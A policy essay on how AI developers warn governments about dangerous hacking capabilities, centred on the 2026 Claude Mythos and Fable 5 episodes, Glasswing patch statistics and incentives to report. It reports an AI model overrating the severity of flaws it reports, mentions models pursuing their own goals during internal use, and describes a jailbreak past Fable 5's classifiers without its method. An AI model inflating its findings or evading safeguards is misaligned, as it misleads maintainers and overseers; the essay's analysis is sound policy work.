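The case against 90 days was mostly about competition. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concede that companies that take part release models later than those that don't, and that someone could sincerely think the security gain is too small to justify slowing American AI. They also doubt that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the resources to review every model, since companies had recently released six in three months. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports another worry, that a long American review might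 stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

A longer notice period can give defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers have the model. Frazier and Rozenshtein think this benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to Engadget about operators of critical infrastructure, but did not endorse a particular number of days.

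The worry that a longer review would strain testing capacity is weaker than it seems, because the length of the review doesn't change how many models testers must get through each month. If companies release two models a month, about six are with the testers at any time under a 90-day review and about two under a 30-day review, but the testers must still finish two a month. A shorter review gives them less room to catch up when several models arrive together.

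The competition argument is stronger, particularly if rivals abroad do not wait. But the two sides seem to have bargained over how much delay companies would accept, not how long repairs take. Fourteen days would have been too short for almost any repair that had to wait for the government's checks. Ninety days would have been enough for many existing patches, but not for a new vaccine. Software makers that get the model as trusted partners may start their repairs only after the government has had its turn with it.

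### The adaptation period

Governments still have time to prepare after one company releases a model with a new capability. The company's safeguards may block many attackers until they can download a model with the same capability and remove any safeguards. The *adaptation period* is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called it an "adaptation buffer" in 2025 and argued that governments should use it to prepare, because they cannot keep most capabilities scarce for long.

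*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the period ends because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can build a capable model, restricting access to any one of them protects less. The alternative is to reduce the harm a capability does once people have it, by making attacks harder to attempt, making them less likely to succeed, or limiting the damage afterwards. For the hospital, this could mean prosecuting ransomware gangs, patching the server, and practising with paper records.

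Estimates of how long the period lasts vary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Epoch's figures are based on general benchmark scores, so the lag in hacking or biology could differ.

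On these figures, a 30-day notice followed by a lag of three to twelve months gives defenders roughly four to thirteen months before anyone can download a model with that capability. That is enough time to patch most ordinary software, but perhaps not to build up medical stocks. The developer cannot extend this deadline, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

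The period starts when the capability first exists, which may be well before anyone outside the company hears of it. If a developer finishes training in January and tells the government in April, hospitals lose three months they could have used to prepare.

### Warning before training or internal use

A model can also cause harm before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) gives three ways: a thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals while working inside the company. Tests just before release come too late to prevent such harm during internal use, which may have begun months earlier. METR also points out that training is harder to undo than deployment, because a company can take a model offline, but someone might still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. METR recommends testing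 for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest, and forecasting them before training.

One of the models behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, which supports this argument. Internal use can also be extensive. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that thousands of Google's employees were already using the model on the day the first outsiders got access.

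A notice before training would have to rely on predictions. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies tell their governments when training will start and end, how much computing power and what data they will use, and whether they expect the model to approach a danger threshold. Officials could check these details against one another, because capability tends to rise predictably with computing power and data. If a company reported a very large training run but expected little improvement, officials would have reason to ask why. The dates would also let testers reserve staff and cyber agencies plan a response. Belfield thinks the paperwork would be light because companies already have this information, but accepts that some of it is commercially sensitive and should go only to governments.

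OpenAI gave two early public warnings in 2025. On 18 June it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, meaning they could help people with only basic training create known biological threats. It released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, 29 days later. On 10 December it gave a similar warning about hacking. Its models' scores on exercises in breaking into practice systems had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and it said it would plan as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. It released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026, 57 days after the warning.

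Ideally, a forecast would give more time than these gaps allowed. Twenty-nine days was far too short to build up medical stocks. Fifty-seven days might have been enough for many patches if OpenAI had specified what to patch, but it could not because it had not finished the models it was warning about. OpenAI also lacked definite evidence that either model had reached the threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

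The main drawback of warning early is that the warning is less certain. Belfield acknowledges that training can produce surprises even when companies and governments predict as well as they can. But an early warning needs less certainty to justify action, because people have time to do more. In the earlier invented example, replacing the hospitals' records system was worthwhile if the chance of attack was at least 25% and there was time to do the whole job. If a late start halved the benefit, the chance had to be at least 50%. So a forecast of 30% a year ahead would justify the work, but a finding of 45% a month ahead would not.

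Early forecasts are most useful for steps that are slow to start and worth taking anyway, such as training staff or reserving vaccine production.

### Delaying and staging a release

A developer that cannot warn earlier can delay the release, or stage it so that defenders get the model before everyone else. Google began a staged release of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. At first, the only users outside the company were members of its Fairwind Program for vetted cybersecurity defenders. Riley reports that the programme had signed up more than 650 organisations in under a month, including the large security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and that members got a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. Google was still strengthening its safeguards against misuse. According to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala,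 2026), paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were due to get the model next, but Google gave no date for a general launch.

Staging is probably better for hospitals than a plain delay of the same length, because defenders can use the model to find flaws while attackers wait. Its value depends on who gets early access. A security company can protect thousands of customers at once, but only the maker of the records software can repair it properly, and a small maker may not know to apply. Giving more organizations access also increases the number of people who could leak or misuse an unrestricted model.

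In a different kind of delay, Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. The company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

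In the same essay, Amodei mentioned other delays that are easy to confuse with this one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, but also quotes Amodei's separate statement that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while testing continued. As an experiment, it will now wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

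All of these pauses were meant to give Anthropic time to improve its own safeguards. Hospitals can also use the extra time, but only if someone tells them what to do with it. If a developer added six weeks to the 30-day notice in the first example, the time for repairs would rise from 10 days to 52, well above the median time for installing a patch.

Competition limits how much time one company can add by waiting. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is two months behind and does not wait, attackers can get much the same capability from the rival by the third month of a delay, so the hospitals need to have finished preparing by then.

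## The warning about Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic warned the US government about Claude Mythos roughly four weeks before announcing it, close to the 30-day maximum that the executive order later set. The company then withheld the model from the general public, which gave defenders more time than the notice alone did. Senior officials soon took the warning seriously, but most of the repairs that outsiders can count came from companies and software projects that dealt directly with Anthropic.

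### From private briefings to the limited release

Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that by about 10 March 2026 Anthropic had told officials that a powerful new model significantly increased the risk of cyberattacks. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities, for both attack and defence, before any external release. It is unclear whether Anthropic asked the officials to do anything specific.

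The public found out about Claude Mythos by accident on 26 March. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement where anyone could find it, which the company blamed on human error. The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It also set out a plan to let selected organisations use the model first, to give them a head start on repairing their code. Three days later, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

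About a week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and two security companies. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) says they asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes what appears to be the same call. Vance, alarmed by a White House briefing, said that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants with attacks that local governments could not handle, and told the executives, "We all need to work together on this." He had identified some of the people most at risk, but it is unclear whether anyone on the call agreed to contact them.

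Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. They would use a version called Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so they could begin repairs while officials were still deciding how to respond.

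### The Treasury's meeting with the banks

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. They also encouraged the banks to use Mythos to look for flaws, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

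This meeting was probably the government's most effective delivery of the warning. The bank chiefs could order the work and pay for it, and the Federal Reserve's examiners already knew their operations well. But Bessent and Powell invited only banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system, and these were the least likely to miss the news. JPMorgan, for example, was already a Glasswing partner. Small-town banks, which Vance had worried about, were not invited. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to the model.

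There is some evidence of what banks changed. Kutler and Weldon (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos*, cite a Deloitte article that found many institutions setting up command centres and procedures for sorting and escalating flaws. They also quote Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer at M&T Bank, who said that most institutions had "no clear owner for how quickly something gets fixed". The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Stopping one fraud is little evidence that the bank had become harder to hack, and none of these accounts gives the number of flaws that banks repaired.

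Other companies got more general advice. A week after the meeting, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell published *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo that recommended faster patching, checks on software suppliers, tighter access controls and better detection of intruders. The firm acknowledged that none of these measures was new.

### Britain, Canada and Germany

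The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned to meet banks and insurers. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Germany's cybersecurity agency examined the model too, and the agency's president expected "upheavals" in how people deal with software flaws.

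Foreign regulators reacted within days, but getting access to Mythos took much longer. According to Kutler and Weldon, Bailey said at the end of May that British banks had still not worked out how to get it. The banks could benefit when Microsoft or another partner fixed software that banks everywhere use, but they could not use the model to search for flaws in programs they had written themselves.

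### Where the federal response stalled

American agencies had trouble getting access too. In April several asked whether they could use Mythos, and the Office of Management and Budget replied that it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unconditional use of its models.

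CISA had no access to Mythos as of 21 April, according to two unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Scoop*, which also says that the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on what the model could do. CISA could have used the briefing to urge hospitals to patch faster, but without the model it could not check for itself which hospital systems were most exposed. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

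In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Decoder reports that officials had security concerns and worried that more users would limit the government's own access, because Anthropic was short of computing power. The security concern had some basis, since unauthorised users had recently reached the model through an outside supplier's systems. The concern about computing power is harder to assess without knowing how much the government needed, but a shortage would mean that the government was competing for access with companies that run critical infrastructure.

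The White House chose Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lead its response. This made one person responsible for the work, but Ramkumar and colleagues write that his control over access frustrated other officials who wanted more say. On 21 May the president withdrew a draft executive order, and on 2 June he signed a weaker one.

Also on 2 June, eight weeks after the first release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would get access once each had met the company's security requirements. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which had been scarce among the first partners.

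On 10 June, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). By then, officials had known about the model for at least three months. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that the government temporarily restricted Anthropic's newer models later that month, and that more than a hundred executives complained that this had taken the best models away from defenders.

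### California's awareness bulletin

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (CAL-CSIC), a state office, published a warning for public bodies and their partners on 28 April. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) is a "joint information awareness bulletin" based on public sources, and it wrongly dates the limited release to 14 April. It gives a good explanation of the danger, which is that agencies may have less time to find exposed systems, decide which patches matter most and install them before an attack.

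The center then lists 14 recommendations, including these:

- *Immediately:* Require multi-factor authentication, change default passwords, secure remote access, take unnecessary administrative pages off the public internet, and enrol staff in the center's alerts.
- *Within 30 to 90 days:* Patch critical flaws faster, divide networks so that an intruder cannot move around easily, and improve inventories of equipment and software.
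- *Longer term:* "Strengthen workforce resilience" and "Build resilience for under-resourced organizations".

The immediate steps are sensible. Most are cheap and also protect against ordinary criminals, so they are worth taking even if the warning about Mythos turns out to be exaggerated. Enrolling staff in alerts also gives the center better contacts for the next warning. The later steps are vaguer. A county hospital could follow the advice to patch faster by cutting its patching time from 60 days to 59, and it is hard to say what specific actions would strengthen workforce resilience.

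The center did not say who in each organisation should take these steps. It provided a phone number and email address for questions and incident reports but did not ask readers to report what they had done, so the bulletin gave it no way to know whether a hospital had followed the advice or even opened the file. The center recognised that public bodies have limited resources and patch slowly because they can't easily take their systems offline, but the bulletin offered them no money or staff.

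The center could not list the affected products because Anthropic was keeping most unrepaired flaws secret until the products' makers had fixed them. But it could have made at least one request easy to check: "By 15 May, the head of IT at each county hospital should close every administrative page that does not need to be on the internet, and tell us how many are still open."

### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

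Project Glasswing provides better evidence of repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. But many partners repair their own products without publishing the details. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

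Open-source software is code that anyone can inspect and use, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scans open-source projects with its models, reports flaws to the maintainers and publishes a running count on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Openwall (2026) preserves the counts of reports and patches from the dashboard's launch in May.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
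|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still waiting for one tripled. Maintainers fixed 532 more flaws between May and November, while Anthropic reported almost 3,500 more. Some maintainers had asked the company in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

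Critics often cite a lower number of repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, up by 15 since September, based on the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. The company's total of 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to its report. That total was 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so it has risen by 208. The higher figure is probably the better estimate of patches, but it depends on Anthropic's own tracking. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected more generally to the company withholding details of its findings.

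The critics have a stronger case about the burden on maintainers. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the flaws outside security firms reviewed were real, but those firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The company sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without that check, sometimes because maintainers asked for them. Claude also tends to overrate the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck has its own commercial interest because it sells data on software flaws, but false reports do leave volunteer maintainers less time for real ones.

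Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says much of the difference arose because these companies did not have to report a flaw to someone else and wait for a fix. A released patch protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic's dashboard does not measure installation.

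### Which links held

The notice to the government and the early access for companies were separate warnings with different results. The table shows how each did on the seven steps from finding to readback.

| Step | Notice to the government | Early access and reports to software makers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Held; British government tests supported it | Held; partners found thousands of flaws |
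| Message | Unclear; known accounts describe a general danger | Mostly held; reports identified particular flaws but often overrated them |
| Judgement | Held; senior officials treated it as urgent | Held for partners, but checking could not keep up with the findings |
| Delivery | Held for the largest banks; weak for small banks, hospitals and water plants | Held for large software makers; most open-source findings had not reached maintainers by November |
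| Plan and means | Failed; agencies lacked access and guidance | Held for companies with engineers; weak for volunteers |
| Action | Mostly meetings and policy; few repairs that outsiders can check | Partly held; makers released hundreds of patches, but installation is unknown |
| Readback | None made public | Partly held; maintainers acknowledged 3,635 of 5,087 reports |

The government's main problem was that it had no plan. Officials accepted the danger within weeks but spent months negotiating who could use the model. With an existing agreement for early access to models like Mythos and a list of small utilities to help first, CISA could have started work in March. The largest banks did better partly because their regulators and security teams already existed.

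The notice's effect is easy to overstate. The leaked draft shows that Anthropic was already planning a limited release in March, although Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the company had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". The notice did help prompt Vance's call and probably contributed to the bank meeting and the executive order, but the leak and the public announcement also put pressure on officials.

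The repairs were mostly due to early access. Mozilla's engineers could fix Firefox without the government's permission, and open-source maintainers could act on Anthropic's reports even if no official had read a briefing. The government may have slowed this work by opposing the expansion of access in April, although wider access would also have let more people leak or misuse the model.

### The missing comparison

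None of these figures shows how many repairs the warnings caused. Software makers were already using AI to find flaws, and some would have found the same ones. Garrity identified 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before the company reported them. By November the ledger contained more than 1,600 duplicates, which suggests others were often finding the same flaws.

Counting attacks does not settle the question either. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The patches may have come in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. Comparing American banks that had Mythos with British banks that did not is also inconclusive, because the British banks had heard the warning too and the two groups differ in many other ways.

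Anthropic could still run a fair test of whether reporting flaws in open-source software gets them repaired. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reviewed flaws had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and many were waiting because the company lacked the capacity to report them. If Anthropic reported flaws of similar severity in random order, it could compare repair rates for reported flaws and those still waiting, much as the Heartbleed researchers did when they sent notices in two batches. The flaws have to wait anyway, so this need not delay the work overall. The test would not show what the notice to the government achieved, because there was only one federal government to notify and so nothing to compare it with.

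## Why developers' warnings are doubted, penalised or withheld

Senior officials believed Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026, but some critics thought it was marketing. In June the government cited similar dangers when it forced two newer Anthropic models off the market. A developer deciding whether to report its next finding therefore has to consider that nobody may believe it, or that officials may believe it and restrict the product.

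### The interested messenger

A company that warns about its own model is also advertising it. If the company then asks for rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, the warning may also help it compete with them. The warning may still be true, but these motives make it weaker evidence, because the company might have issued it even if it weren't.

In the invented hospital example, the developer's warning raised the probability of an attack from 5% to about 17%, assuming false alarms in 20% of cases where no attack was coming. If commercial motives raised that false alarm rate to 60%, 1,000 cases would produce 40 correct alarms and 570 false ones, so a warning would raise the probability to only about 7%. This is still above the 5% needed to justify blocking the records server's internet connections. Officials who distrust a developer should want more evidence before they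 take expensive measures, but distrust alone may not be a good reason to skip the cheap ones.

A warning is also more convincing if the sender loses something by giving it. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the public, and a company that only wanted publicity would be less likely to do that. Anthropic may have given up less than it appeared to, though, because it was short of computing power and might have struggled to serve everyone.

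### The charge of hype

Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival developer OpenAI, dismissed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Days later, on 7 May, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams, according to Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site relaying reports by The Decoder and CNBC. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports an expert's view that the warnings were "pure hype" and describes Anthropic as presenting itself as the only AI company that people can trust.

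Critics could point to Anthropic's conduct. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) lists what the company did in six months: it published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, weakened its safety pledge, withheld Mythos, called for an industry slowdown, and filed to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company also released a public version of a Mythos-class model less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic says the safeguards had improved. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch.

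The best-known accusation came before Mythos, in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to use fear to get its industry's rules written to suit itself. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, explain that Sacks was attacking Anthropic's lobbying for federal and state regulation, so the remark is little evidence of whether he thought Mythos was dangerous. In June 2026, as an adviser to the administration, Sacks defended the restrictions on Anthropic's newer models and wrote that the problem, "while serious, should be easily resolved". Someone can consistently think both that a company exploits fear for political gain and that its model is a real threat.

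Tests by people who do not sell Mythos are the best answer to the charge of hype. Britain's AI Security Institute ran simulated attacks, and the results supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. These tests could not show how often the model would succeed against a real hospital whose staff were watching for intruders, or whether the regulations Anthropic preferred were wise.

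Other people can also exaggerate a developer's warning. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An American official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA had been testing its internal networks in an authorised exercise. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* gives both accounts.

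### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5, the public version, came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

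Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials. According to Anthropic, on the afternoon of 12 June the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat.

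A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

The officials' security case went beyond one jailbreak. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then expanded it by about 50. The additions included a South Korean telecoms company that the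 administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecoms company when officials asked, but the episode damaged trust. The NSA was already pushing for export controls before Fable came out.

Officials also disliked how Anthropic responded to Amazon's report. One told Politico, in a passage quoted by IAPP, that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". In Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first refused to treat the jailbreak as a real issue. A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the problem.

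It was reasonable to act before the evidence was complete. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of the model's hacking ability, anyone could have used it over the weekend, and officials could not have undone the damage. But the ban on Fable lasted 18 days, and the evidence looked weaker as people examined it. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom the company showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

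Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on future releases, and disclose malicious use of either model. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

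The controls also affected people defending the government's own networks. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. According to the official who spoke to The Economist's editor, the NSA's red teams, which attack its networks to find weaknesses, lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Before the letter went out, the Commerce Department could have asked which government teams relied on the model.

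### A power without a procedure

Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process and did not authorise mandatory licensing. Lutnick relied on export law instead. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for treating access to an AI model as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to treat remote access as an export, which suggests that the department may not already have had it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn Lutnick's order.

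Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what technical tests the decision was based on, whether the department had held other models to the same standard, when officials first told Anthropic of their concerns, and who could restore access. With an established procedure, most of the answers would have been known in advance. Hendrix (2026) argues in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the episode shows the need for a more stable regulatory system.

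Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But the company objected that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

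OpenAI received a gentler request less than two weeks later. Two White House offices, those for cyber policy and for science and technology, asked it to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026), Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

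The government wanted to test the model's security before a wider release. The preview began on 26 June with a first group of 20 partners (Quartz, 2026), and the general release followed on 9 July. The 13-day delay was a fairly small drawback given the extra testing, and it disrupted customers much less than withdrawing a model they already used. OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making the arrangement permanent, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders who needed them.

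In July a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI was legally free to refuse. But the government had just shut down a rival's products, and no published rule set out the consequences of refusing.

### How restrictions change the incentive to warn

Amazon, which partly owns Anthropic and has invested at least $13 billion in it, made the report that led to the June controls. It told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, as security researchers usually do. It then had a brief conversation with officials that helped to shut down Anthropic's products. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their employer had "snitched". The next company to find such a flaw may tell only the developer.

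Developers also have less reason to publish alarming test results. An administration official told Axios in June that models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and that weaker ones were not a national security threat. A company whose model scores just above that level can avoid this requirement by testing it less thoroughly.

Let R be the cost to a developer of having its model restricted, *a* the chance that reporting a danger leads to a restriction, *b* the chance that officials find out without a report, and F the extra penalty for hiding it. Assuming that officials restrict any model whose danger they discover for themselves, reporting is the cheaper choice only if:

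aR < b(R + F)

Suppose a restriction would cost a company $500 million, and the chance of it is 30% if the company reports and 20% if it stays silent. Reporting then has an expected cost of $150 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of $100 million plus a fifth of the penalty for not reporting, so reporting is cheaper only if the penalty is more than $250 million. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's law, would make almost no difference.

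Companies also care about their reputations, and many of their employees want to prevent harm, so they are probably less cynical than the calculation implies. After the June controls, Anthropic promised more reporting. It offered officials earlier access to its models and said it would notify them of significant jailbreaks. But it had a strong incentive to make such promises because it was trying to get its main product back. A harder test of its willingness to warn governments is whether it reports a danger that nobody else has noticed.

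### Warnings that stay inside companies

An employee who discovers a danger usually has to persuade colleagues who are trying to release a product. When Amazon reported the jailbreak, Fable was two days old and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic judged the jailbreak to be minor and may well have been right, but a company in that position is poorly placed to judge.

Lawyers may also discourage written warnings. If someone later uses the model to attack a hospital, a memo predicting the attack could help the hospital prove in court that the developer knew about the danger. A private notice to officials can leak and make investors ask why the company did not tell them. Staff may therefore discuss a problem in a meeting without writing it down, which leaves the government with nothing to act on.

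Some employees fear for their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

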